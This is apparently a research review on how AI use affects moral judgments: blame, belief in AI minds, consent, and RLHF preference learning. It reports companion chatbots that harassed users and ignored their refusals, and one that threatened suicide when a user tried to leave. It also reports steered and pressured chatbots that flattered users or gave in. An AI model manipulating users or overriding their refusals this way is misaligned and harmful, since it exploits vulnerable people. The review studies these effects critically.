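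Even 27% may overstate the effect of removing the AI. No group of jurors divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation in people's answers. The jurors had also learned legal tests for fault beforehand, so their percentages don't measure moral blame alone.

The jurors mostly kept fault separate from the question of who would pay. In the last part of the experiment, some learned of a legal rule under which a small change in the percentages of fault could eliminate the victim's compensation or make the company liable for all of it. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts then crossed the rule's threshold in either direction, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned of such a rule.

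### Punishing people who followed an AI's advice

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) measured how much people would pay to punish someone who had acted selfishly on an AI's advice. Decision-makers chose either to keep 100 points, which were worth real money, or to keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or another participant that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. A representative sample of 633 Americans then evaluated the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

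Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points punishing people who had been selfish without any advice, 6.1 points punishing those who had ignored advice to be generous, and 4.3 points punishing those who had followed advice to be selfish. Following advice to be selfish therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether the advice came from the AI (4.33) or a human (4.35). The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference between AI and human advice of more than about a third of a point.

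The evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a single slider. They gave the adviser 38 points out of 100 when a human had recommended the selfish choice and 36 when the AI had. This small difference is in the direction Nyilasy and colleagues would predict, and the slider could have produced it in the same way. Leib and colleagues point out that the slider made evaluators think about both parties at once, while in the punishment task they could punish only the decision-maker. A two-point gap may also be too small to affect what anyone is willing to pay.

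An AI's advice seems to work as an excuse about as well as a person's. In this experiment, though, the decision-makers had not asked for the advice. Someone who asks a chatbot for reasons to keep the money might get less sympathy.

### Does unfair treatment by an AI make people indifferent?

If people blame an AI less than a person for the same wrong, being wronged by AI might affect how they respond to wrongdoing in general. In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,425 people in four experiments, each using a two-stage game.

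In the first stage, an allocator divides money or tasks, and the participant has to accept the result. The division is always unfair, with the participant getting much less than a third party (Longoni, 2025, *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes*). The researchers tell some participants that the allocator is an AI and others that it is a human.

The second stage is a punishment game, in which participants can give up some of their own reward to punish a different player, a human who treated someone else unfairly. From the second experiment on, the game also includes a player who behaved fairly, and punishing the unfair player rewards the fair one. The table shows how many participants chose to punish.

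| Experiment | Participants | After an unfair human | After an unfair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: money in both stages | 499 | 19% | 12% |
| 2a: a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 88% | 78% |
| 2b: a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 84% | 74% |
| 3: time in the first stage, real consequences in the second | 1,004 | 77% | 64% |

In every experiment, across four samples, people whom an AI had treated unfairly were less willing to punish an unfair human afterwards than people whom a human had treated unfairly. Leniency towards the AI can't explain this, because the player they could punish was human. They also blamed the AI less than the other group blamed the human allocator, and Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that this weaker blame lowered their desire to act against injustice.

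Three of the researchers go further in The Next Web's *Unfair decisions by AI could make us indifferent to bad behaviour by humans* (2024), writing that participants showed "a kind of desensitisation to others' bad behaviour". Desensitisation means that people respond less than they did before, or less than they otherwise would have. The experiments compare an unfair AI only with an unfair human, and have no group that received a fair division or skipped the first stage.

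The results of Experiment 2a in the table can be explained in at least two ways. If 78% of people would have punished the unfair player without being treated badly first, then bad treatment by the AI had no effect and bad treatment by a human raised the figure to 88%. If 88% would have punished the player anyway, then the human had no effect and the AI lowered the figure to 78%. The finding about blame fits the first explanation at least as well as the second, because people who blame someone for cheating them may still be angry when they meet another cheat, and those who don't blame the AI have less anger to carry over.

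For some purposes the missing group doesn't matter. If a company replaces a manager who allocates shifts unfairly with software that is just as unfair, the right comparison is between an unfair human and an unfair AI. These results suggest that the staff might become less willing to stand up to a colleague who mistreats somebody. But if AI systems start making unfair decisions where nobody made any before, only a comparison with people who were left alone can show whether those decisions make people less willing to stand up to mistreatment.

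In the three experiments with a fair player, the same choice punished the unfair player and rewarded the fair one, so participants may have made it less often because they were less interested in helping the fair player. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since the effect also appeared in Experiment 1, which had no fair player. Someone who declines to pay for punishment may also still think the unfair player did wrong. Each participant experienced only one unfair decision before the second stage, so it's unknown whether the effect lasts or whether it grows after months of unfair decisions.

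### Do regular users assign blame differently?

There is very little evidence on whether experience with AI changes whom people blame. None of these studies directly compares the blame judgments of people who use AI regularly with those of people who don't, and none follows anyone as they start using it.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this, with one experiment before the release of ChatGPT and one after. The difference between the two groups was 9.9 percentage points in the earlier experiment and 10.2 in the later one, so the spread of chatbots doesn't seem to have changed this effect much. But the later sample probably mixed daily users with people who had hardly tried a chatbot, and opposite changes could have cancelled out.

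Joo measured familiarity with AI, and controlling for it did not change the main results, so familiarity doesn't explain why people blame a humanlike AI more. That finding doesn't show whether people who know AI well blame it more or less than others do. Leib and colleagues also asked evaluators how much they used systems such as ChatGPT, but their main analysis doesn't separate users from non-users.

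Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors how much agency and experience (the capacity to feel) they saw in the AI systems they used every day. Jurors who saw more of either gave the AI in the cases slightly more fault, but the correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and neither differed significantly from zero. Two-thirds of the jurors said that their AI could feel no pain or pleasure at all, so the ratings of experience varied little, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The questions also measured how jurors saw AI rather than how much they used it.

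It is unclear whether regular use would lead people to blame AI more or less. If it leads them to see more of a mind in AI, Joo's results suggest they will blame it more. But people who write instructions for an AI every day may come to see it as a tool that does what its user says, and then they would blame the user more.

AI systems are changing too, and more of them now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments blamed an AI much more when it had chosen the means itself, so people might blame AI more in surveys over the years even if their standards stayed the same. A randomised trial lasting months could show whether using AI changes those standards. Participants would need to rate each party separately and say whether they think a machine can be to blame at all. If more people came to think it can, the average blame could rise even if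 those who already blamed machines became no harsher.

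## Do people who spend time with AI come to see it as having a mind and moral standing?

Blaming an AI is different from thinking it can be wronged, which depends largely on whether people think it can feel. The best evidence on whether using a chatbot changes that belief comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to what they call relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed an interest in the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks between April and June 2025, and about 90% stayed to the end.

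### Making a chatbot warmer by degrees

Kirk and colleagues changed how warm a chatbot was by altering the calculations inside the model. Instructing the chatbot to be warm would be simpler, but a user can tell it to stop. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, which a series of layers alters before the model picks its next word. The researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, one written to build a relationship with the user and the other to avoid one. They used these pairs to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's numbers at one of the middle layers makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely.

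Kirk and colleagues made their five versions of Llama 3.1 by adding the whole vector to the model's numbers, adding half of it, leaving it out, subtracting half and subtracting the whole. For example, if three of the model's numbers are 2, 5 and 1, and the matching numbers in the vector are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, adding the whole vector gives 2.4, 4.8 and 1.6. Adding half gives 2.2, 4.9 and 1.3, and subtracting the whole gives 1.6, 5.2 and 0.4. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation, the steered model hardly changed, whereas models given only written instructions changed a great deal.

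The vector affected sycophancy as well as warmth. On a standard test, the model's rate of sycophancy rose from 37% when the researchers subtracted 1.5 times the vector to 89% when they added 1.5 times the vector. The trial used a narrower range, but the warmer versions probably also agreed with their users more.

The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about their emotional and personal lives and the other half to debate UK policy. Separately, they gave a random half of the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

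### What a month of conversation changed

At the end of the month, participants rated from 0 to 100 how conscious AI assistants seemed when they used them. People who had used the two relationship-seeking versions gave ratings 11 points higher than people who had used the two relationship-avoiding ones. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised the ratings by about 5 points, and using a chatbot with a memory raised them by about 4.5.

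An AI can seem conscious to someone who doesn't believe that it is, so the researchers asked about belief separately. Their five questions covered whether AI assistants are actually conscious, can feel emotions, are aware of their own existence, get upset when insulted and feel pleased when thanked. The relationship-seeking versions scored 4.9 points higher on the average of these five, though most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. A five-point difference could come from one person in 20 going from "definitely not" to "definitely", or from everyone becoming slightly less sure, and the average can't show which.

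The questions were about AI assistants in general, so people seem to have drawn conclusions about other systems from the one they knew. Random assignment makes it very likely that the versions caused the difference. But participants answered the questions only once, at the end, so nobody can tell whether the warm versions raised belief or the cold ones lowered it. Some participants may also have believed what the chatbot implied about itself, since the warm versions talked as if they had feelings. A warm version that denied having feelings would have shown how much of the effect came from such talk.

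In a separate study, Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 other people a single session with one of the same five versions and asked them about consciousness a month later. The relationship-seeking versions changed belief by only 0.9 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole.

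That may be right, but the comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. People in the four-week trial also answered in the same session as their last conversation, while people in the other study answered after a month without any. One conversation might change beliefs just as much at first, and the effect of 20 conversations might also fade within a month.

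### From one chatbot to the next

People who already have an AI companion bring their view of it to other chatbots, according to *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 110 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai. Participants first rated their own companion, then talked to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. The table shows how many points higher they rated their own companion on a seven-point scale.

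| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Agency (planning and acting) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Experience (feeling) | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In the first week, participants rated the new chatbot almost as high in agency as their own companion, and those who rated their companion highly also rated the new chatbot highly. Their ratings of the new chatbot fell in the second week and then partly recovered. Hwang and colleagues describe this recovery as convergence, and they predict from fitted curves that most ratings of the two would match after two to four more conversations. But the gaps in humanlikeness and agency were still wider in the fourth week than in the first. By then 26 of the 110 participants had also left the study, and those who stayed may have liked the chatbot more.

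Ratings of the new chatbot's capacity to feel never moved closer to those of the companion. Participants seem to have assumed that one chatbot can do roughly what another can, but that their own companion feels more. Feeling matters more for moral standing than ability does. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues did become more willing to attribute feelings to AI in general, but the warm versions had expressed feelings to them for a month. Hwang and colleagues had simply instructed their chatbot to be a companion that listens and responds briefly.

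### Does it carry over to other people?

Guingrich and Graziano theorize that when an AI seems to have experiences, people deal with it using the same mental habits they use with other people, so the way they treat it may affect how they treat each other. Someone who snaps at a chatbot every evening might become quicker to snap at a spouse, and someone who is patient with it might become more patient with other people.

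*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested part of this theory. It randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and analysed the 155 who finished. The two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives or how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5), but this difference had disappeared by the end.

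Guingrich and Graziano emphasise comparisons among the 78 people who used Replika. Those who began with a stronger wish to connect with others anthropomorphised the chatbot more, with a correlation of 0.40. Those who anthropomorphised it more reported a larger effect on their relationships, with a correlation of 0.52, and tended to describe that effect as good. In a mediation analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between the wish to connect and the reported effect. Guingrich and Graziano think anthropomorphism may be a core part of how chatbots influence people's dealings with one another.

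The results for the word games are a reason to doubt this. Participants also attributed some mental states to the games, and those who attributed more reported larger effects on their relationships. In the mediation models, this link was about as strong for the word games (0.31) as for Replika (0.30). A game like Wordle is unlikely to have affected anyone's friendships by seeming to have a mind. More likely, some people give stronger answers to any question researchers ask, which could also explain part of the Replika result.

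The trial also relied on what participants said about their own relationships. It did not measure how they treated anyone or what they judged to be wrong, so it did not test the moral part of the theory. Carry-over might not run in the expected direction. Guingrich and Graziano cite an experiment by Kim and McGill (2023) in which people watched a video of a robot either dancing like a human or moving objects. Those who saw it dance were afterwards more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers.

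### Believing in a mind without caring about it

None of these trials measured whether participants thought it was wrong to mistreat an AI. Someone can believe a being feels and still give its interests little weight, as many people do with the animals they eat. Pauketat and colleagues, who ran the Corion experiment on autonomy, repeated it with sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, in place of autonomy. They told 256 Americans either that the fictional assistant had moods and could feel intense pleasure in a cool breeze, or that it had no senses or emotions.

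Describing Corion as sentient raised average ratings of its sentience from 6 to 69 out of 100 (d = 2.9). It raised agreement with statements of moral concern, such as that considerations of fairness apply to AIs, by only about 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale (d = 0.26). Scores on a second scale, about how people should treat AIs, rose by about a third of a point, just short of statistical significance. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, whether Corion was described as sentient accounted for about half of the variation in how much mind people saw in it, after allowing for its autonomy, but about 2% of the variation in each measure of moral concern.

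The contrast comes partly from what participants were asked. They rated Corion's mind but then gave their moral views on robots and AIs in general, so they might have decided that Corion deserves respect without changing their minds about ordinary chatbots. Even so, the link between perceived sentience and moral concern looks weak. If a rise of 63 points in perceived sentience adds 0.4 of a point to moral concern, the 4.9-point difference that Kirk and colleagues found would add about 0.03 at the same rate. The true figure could be higher, because a belief formed over a month with a real chatbot may matter more to people than one about an imaginary assistant.

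Describing Corion as sentient had an even less predictable effect on people's support for banning advanced AI, raising it in one experiment, lowering it in another and making no difference in a third.

An AI can also argue directly that digital minds matter. In an online experiment, researchers asked 400 Americans to imagine digital humans, complete computer simulations of human bodies and brains, and told them that digital humans would have the same capacity to suffer as biological ones. GPT-4o then held four rounds of conversation with each participant. It argued to some that harming a digital human would be as wrong as harming an ordinary person, and made the same argument about chimpanzees to others.

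People in the first group rated harming a digital human at 44 before the conversation and 57 afterwards, on a scale where 100 meant as bad as harming an ordinary person. Compared with the change among people who had discussed chimpanzees, this was a medium-sized effect (d = 0.59). Ratings of how much digital humans could suffer also rose, from 54 to 64. The starting harm rating shows how sceptical people were, since the description had already given the answer as 100. Across both kinds of being, each extra point of perceived capacity to suffer went with about 0.65 points on the harm scale. This link is far closer than in the Corion experiments, but it is a correlation between the same people's answers to neighbouring questions.

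The researchers concede that demand effects probably explain some or much of the change. At the end, participants saw their original answers and could revise them, moments after an AI had told them which view to take. The chimpanzee group felt no such pressure about digital humans, so comparing the groups doesn't remove the problem. An exact digital copy of a human is also much easier to care about than a chatbot. The experiment shows that people's stated views on digital minds can shift quickly, but it gives little evidence of how years of using a chatbot would affect them.

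### What the public believes

Surveys can show whether views have changed as more people use AI. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, runs the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questions a new representative sample of Americans in each wave. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that between 2021 and 2023, Americans became more likely to see minds in AI and their moral concern for AI grew. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that concern rose on questions about particular kinds of AI but did not change significantly on general questions about concern for AIs.

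About one in five Americans in 2023 believed that some AI was already sentient. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the figure was 17% in late 2024, with 45% disagreeing and 38% unsure. The belief did not visibly spread between those two waves of the survey. Because each wave questioned different people, the survey can't show whether or why individuals changed their minds. People who take the possibility of sentient AI seriously also don't necessarily welcome it. Support for a ban on developing it was 58% in 2021 and 66% in 2024.

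The 2024 wave included a second sample, from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. In that sample, 64% had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the representative sample. But only 11% of the Prolific sample thought that sentient AI existed, and the sample showed less moral concern for AI. If conversation alone made people see minds in machines, more of the Prolific sample should have believed in sentient AI.

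This doesn't show that using AI makes people sceptical. The Prolific sample was also better educated, more liberal and less religious. Unmeasured differences may matter more, because the characteristics the researchers analysed, such as age, politics and exposure to AI, together explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. People who read and watched more about AI tended to show more concern. The result still matters for the trials, because Kirk and colleagues, Guingrich and Graziano, and Hwang and colleagues all recruited through Prolific. Their participants may have started out more sceptical about AI minds than the public.

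### Wider concern or a mistake

If belief in AI minds grows with use, some people will see it as moral progress. Humans have been slow to take animal suffering seriously, and the researchers who ran the digital-human experiment fear a failure on the scale of factory farming if sentient digital beings ever exist and people ignore them. On this view, daily contact with AI could help people notice interests they would otherwise overlook.

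Others will see a mistake that companies have induced through design, and their best evidence is the trial by Kirk and colleagues. All five versions of the chatbot ran on the same model. Nobody has shown that adding the vector made the model more conscious. Unless it did, participants came to different conclusions because of the chatbot's manner, not because they had learned anything about whether it could feel. Chatbots on the market have also become more relationship-seeking. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot with a little over a quarter of the vector added.

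People also react strongly to such effects outside experiments. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) describes a software project that used the same general technique to steer a small model towards states resembling pain. The model produced lines such as "I'm broken and I don't know if I can handle it", and many readers demanded that the project be shut down.

A chatbot's design could also mislead people into thinking it has no mind. If Llama 3.1 could feel, the people who talked to its cold versions would be the ones who were mistaken. A company that trained its chatbot to deny having feelings would make people less likely to believe it has them, without giving them better evidence. The trial shows that a chatbot's manner is a poor guide to whether it has a mind, but not which group of participants was closer to the truth.

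Companies now disagree openly about how to act under this uncertainty. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models (Shanklin, 2026, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*). The ban exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). SmarterArticles suggests that the ban might protect the model, the user's own character or the people whom the user deals with later. The last two reasons don't require Claude to feel anything, but they do require cruelty to an AI to affect the user's character or treatment of other people, and the evidence for that is thin.

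Goa notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have both publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. If they are right, the rule can't protect the model and has to rest on the other two reasons. Harkness (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*, warns that the policy could make people see AI as more human. Someone who reads that a company has banned cruelty to its chatbot may reasonably infer that the company thinks the chatbot might suffer. Such a rule could strengthen belief in AI minds even among people who have never used a warm chatbot, though no study has tested this.

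## Does using AI change what people think consent requires?

Someone who believes they can wrong an AI may also believe they need its permission for some things, such as showing other people their conversations. Using AI could also change what people think they owe each other, such as whether they may keep asking after a partner says no, and their views about permission to use a person's data, voice or face. These are separate questions, since a man might ask his chatbot before posting a screenshot of their conversation and still pester his girlfriend after she says no.

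Most of the evidence comes from interviews, online posts and one-off surveys of people who already used AI. These studies can show how users talk about consent, but not what they thought about it before they started using AI.

### Asking a chatbot's permission

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. One member, who loved a companion while knowing it was "'just' code", wondered how other people's companions came to want a relationship and added, "I also don't want to force it". The researchers conclude that users instinctively apply ideas of consent to AI. The post shows that one person did, but not how common the worry is. The forum also bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, so members can't easily debate there whether a companion can consent at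 all.

*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 17 interviews about privacy, and consent came up in several of them. One woman had posted intimate conversations online without asking her AI partner. She felt so guilty that she cried, deleted the posts and confessed to the chatbot, which replied that some moments should stay between the two of them. Another participant complained that a moderator had banned her companion without letting it "say no or yes", and had done so "without my consent", so it's hard to tell whose permission she thought was missing. Some people invited to take part in the study asked their AI partners first, and several then declined.

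People can feel this kind of guilt without believing that the chatbot has feelings, just as they can feel guilty about breaking a promise to a dead relative without thinking the relative will suffer. The woman who deleted her posts may have been following a rule she had learned with human partners.

Other users didn't ask what their chatbot wanted. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people for *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, all of whom had begun a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One man told his companion what he wanted and didn't really ask how she felt. Another would announce that they were going to have an intimate conversation, and the chatbot would agree. An 18-year-old woman told a DeepSeek chatbot that she loved it, and for three or four days it gently turned her down. She said she could accept it if the chatbot didn't feel the same, but she also told it to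 stop refusing because the refusals hurt her, and it eventually said yes.

A "yes" after days of pleading would be doubtful consent from a person, and from a chatbot it tells us very little, because chatbots often give way when users push back, as Anthropic found when it studied flattery. The woman blamed the refusals on the company's restrictions. Some of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed also felt that platform rules limited their partners' autonomy. A user who thinks this way can take an AI's consent seriously and still override its refusals, because they attribute any refusal to the company and any consent to the companion.

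### From chatbots to people

The main fear for human relationships is that an AI partner that always agrees will teach users to disregard refusal. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) make a strong version of this argument in *Invisible No More*, warning that role-play chatbots that act out rape, incest or child sexual abuse can desensitise users and let them rehearse abuse. The warning may be right, but little research supports it yet. Their review of more than 2,300 studies found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six of those were about Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier.

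People might also keep their relationships with AI separate from their relationships with people. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) that people judge conduct by the relationship in which it takes place. For example, people accept a boss giving orders to an employee but not the reverse. On this view, someone who thinks of a chatbot as a tool could command it all day without expecting a spouse to obey. The risk that such expectations carry over should be greater when the chatbot plays a girlfriend or boyfriend, because the user then applies the norms of a human romance to it. Earp and colleagues also warn that unrealistic expectations of AI could spill over into relationships between people.

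One of the men Chen and Hiniker interviewed described something close to this. After his relationship with a companion he had created, he wanted a human partner to be "a little more obedient", though he knew this wasn't realistic. His wish was also about what a partner should be like, and he could hold it while still believing that her refusal would be final.

The same caution applies to *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey from Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies. It covered 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. According to the main text, 60% of frequent users wished their real partner behaved more like their AI companion, though the summary gives the figure as 50%. Some may have wanted a more compliant partner and others a better listener.

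About 9% of the sample often chatted and often role-played with a romantic AI companion. After allowing for age, education and several other characteristics, Willoughby and colleagues estimated that these people had a 28% chance of reporting a highly stable relationship, compared with 42% for everyone else. They were also less likely to report high-quality communication (74% against 82%), but more likely to report high satisfaction (57% against 49%), apparently because they were more satisfied with physical intimacy. People in shaky relationships may be more likely to turn to a companion, so the survey can't show that companions make relationships less stable. Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge this in the text, although one of their headings says that companions do have this effect. These measures also don't show what anyone thinks consent requires, since a couple can communicate badly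 and still take each other's refusals seriously.

### Practice in saying no

The corresponding hope is that people can practise stating their limits with a chatbot, where a clumsy sentence has no social consequences. *Researcher Examines Use of AI in Young Adults' Romantic Lives* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a survey of 1,500 people aged 18 to 21 by Rebecca Ortiz of Syracuse University and her colleagues. About 360 had used AI for romantic companionship. Some said it had helped them learn to flirt, and one had rehearsed how to cheer up a partner. Ortiz also reports that, for some users, companion use was associated with less healthy romantic beliefs and behaviours, though it did not necessarily cause them. The survey asked about romantic boundaries, but Dwyer gives no figures for them. Most of the examples of practice involve approaching someone, which is a different skill from turning someone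 down.

Practice in refusing will help only if the chatbot accepts the refusal. Ortiz found that some companions became sexually aggressive almost as soon as a user showed romantic interest. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper about the same 16 people, describes a woman whose companion made sexual remarks while they were pretending to have dinner. When she told it to stop, it apologised and then started again. When she later tried to leave, it threatened to kill itself.

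Chen and Hiniker fear that such designs teach young adults "distorted scripts" for intimacy. This woman seems to have learned something else, since she said she would now watch for and avoid possessive partners. Someone with less experience, or someone whose companion was gentler and wore them down more slowly, might have drawn a worse lesson.

App reviews show that she wasn't the only user to experience this behaviour. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, started with more than 154,000 Google Play reviews of Replika, written between 2017 and 2023. They kept reviews of moderate length with a negative tone, used a language model to pick out complaints of sexual harassment, and removed its mistakes by hand. In 177 of the remaining 800 reviews, users described persistent misbehaviour, such as advances that continued after they had objected. Other common complaints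 were that the chatbot ignored commands to stop or made advances to users who had chosen a non-romantic relationship.

These reviews are evidence of what some users experienced, but not of how often it happened or whether it changed their attitudes. If anything, the reviewers had kept their standards, because they recognised that the chatbot was ignoring a refusal and objected to it. Users who had come to see such behaviour as normal would have had no reason to complain, so reviews are a poor way to detect the change that people fear.

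Research on older sexual technologies and practices can only partly fill the gap. Willoughby and colleagues draw on studies that link regular pornography use to unrealistic expectations of partners, but a film doesn't respond to the person watching it. A sex doll's owner never hears a refusal and so can't override one, whereas a chatbot can say no and then give in. Studies of doll owners would also face the same self-selection problem as studies of companion users. Human couples who act out a scene in which one partner resists differ from chatbot users because both partners can agree beforehand on a word that really means stop.

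### Data, voices and faces

People who consent to the use of their data may not know what they are agreeing to. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that people can agree to the first use of their data but can't meaningfully agree to everything a generative system might later produce from it. They call this the scope problem. In their example, a voice actor records speech for a system that will narrate audiobooks, but the trained model could also produce hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice in the actor's voice. They also describe a temporality problem. A patient can withdraw consent before an operation, but once a company has trained a model on someone's recordings, it is very hard to remove the recordings' influence.

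The first part of this argument sets too high a standard for consent. Someone who lends a neighbour a car can't foresee every street he will drive down, but the loan is still valid and has limits. If the actor agreed only to audiobooks, using her voice in a political advertisement exceeds her permission but doesn't make that permission invalid. The scope problem is more serious when the agreement sets no limits or nobody can enforce them. The temporality problem is harder to answer, because even a carefully limited agreement is worth less if the actor can't withdraw from it.

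Pistilli and Trevelin argue about what valid consent is and don't report what people believe. Ma and colleagues' interviews give some idea of how users behave. All 17 participants became more willing to share personal information as they grew closer to their AI partners. One hesitated to send ChatGPT a photo of herself, but sent it after the chatbot told her that it wouldn't store the picture and would never force her. A chatbot's promise doesn't determine what the company keeps, so her consent may have rested on a false belief. She later found the setting that stops the company from training on her chats, "hidden away in a corner", and felt deceived.

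Her reaction suggests that she still thought consent required honest information. Other participants had stopped worrying because they thought their privacy was already lost or their data was worthless. Many were stricter about other people's information than about their own, and hid friends' faces and names before sharing anything. Evidently, people can give up their own privacy and still care just as much about other people's permission.

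Sexual images of real people are the hardest test of whether using AI changes what people think consent requires. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite earlier research that found Reddit discussions of deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos, often of real people) largely supported making and sharing them. People who gather to discuss deepfakes are likely to approve of them already, so this can't show that using the technology made anyone more lenient. Willoughby and colleagues found that 11% of their sample regularly used AI to generate sexually explicit content. But they defined AI images as ones that don't represent real people, and leave open what happens when someone makes sexual media featuring a version of their partner.

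Researchers could ask people who use image generators and people who don't to judge the same case, such as a man who makes a nude image of a colleague and shows it to nobody. To allow for self-selection, they would need to ask users when they started and what they use the generators for, and ideally question them again as their use changed.

### A trial that would measure it

None of this research randomly assigned people to use AI or questioned the same people before and after they started using it. Kirk and colleagues, and Guingrich and Graziano, did assign chatbots at random, but their main results concern outcomes such as loneliness, social life and belief in AI consciousness. Kirk and colleagues asked participants before the trial whether relationships between humans and AI are permissible. In a trial about consent, researchers would ask participants what consent requires both before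 and after the trial.

A study could randomly assign adults to four groups, each having short daily conversations with a different chatbot for three months. The first group's companion would agree to everything, the second's would sometimes decline and stick to its answer, and the third's would decline at first but give in under pressure. The fourth group would use a plain assistant with no romantic manner. The requests could be harmless, such as asking to keep talking past an agreed bedtime or to read the companion's diary. Half of each group would also practise refusing requests from their chatbot, which would always accept the refusal.

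Participants would judge new cases involving people before the trial, at its end and three months later. In one case, a woman agrees to a date after saying no five times. In another, a man lets a friend take his photo, and the friend uses it to make an advertisement. Participants would rate separately whether the person had consented, how wrong the act was and how much blame the other party deserved. In a few other cases, they would judge whether a user needs an AI's permission. To measure behaviour, researchers could pair each participant with a stranger who politely refuses a small favour, and count how often the participant asks again. The stranger could then ask for something unwelcome, to see whether the participant can refuse.

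Such a trial is feasible. A comparison of two groups needs about 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). If answers before and after correlate at 0.66, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for moral dilemmas, adjusting for people's earlier answers reduces that to 390 × (1 − 0.66²), or about 220 per group. With some allowance for dropouts, four groups would need roughly 1,000 people in total, half as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited. Testing the refusal practice separately within each group would require more people.

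The most informative comparison would be between the companion that keeps refusing and the one that gives in. If people who had worn down the companion asked the stranger more often but still judged that the woman's sixth answer did not count as consent, they would have picked up a habit without changing their standard. If they also came to accept her answer as a real "yes", their view of what consent requires would have changed.

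## What goes wrong when an AI learns preferences that it also changes?

If spending months with a companion chatbot that gives in under pressure changed what users accept as real consent, those users would probably rate its replies differently too. Companies train chatbots on such ratings, and the usual method treats the ratings as evidence of what people want. It has no way to represent the possibility that the chatbot changed what they want.

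### From choices to scores

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train the chatbot on examples of good answers. They then use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly.

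The reward model connects scores to choices with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and 88% if A is two points ahead. Training uses the formula in reverse, to work out scores from people's choices. If 73 out of 100 people preferred A, the best-fitting scores put A about one point ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the result as a "probabilistic preference predictor".

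In the last stage, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's answers become less like those of the model they started from. The penalty discourages strange answers that the reward model overrates. But *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that it doesn't fix an outdated reward model.

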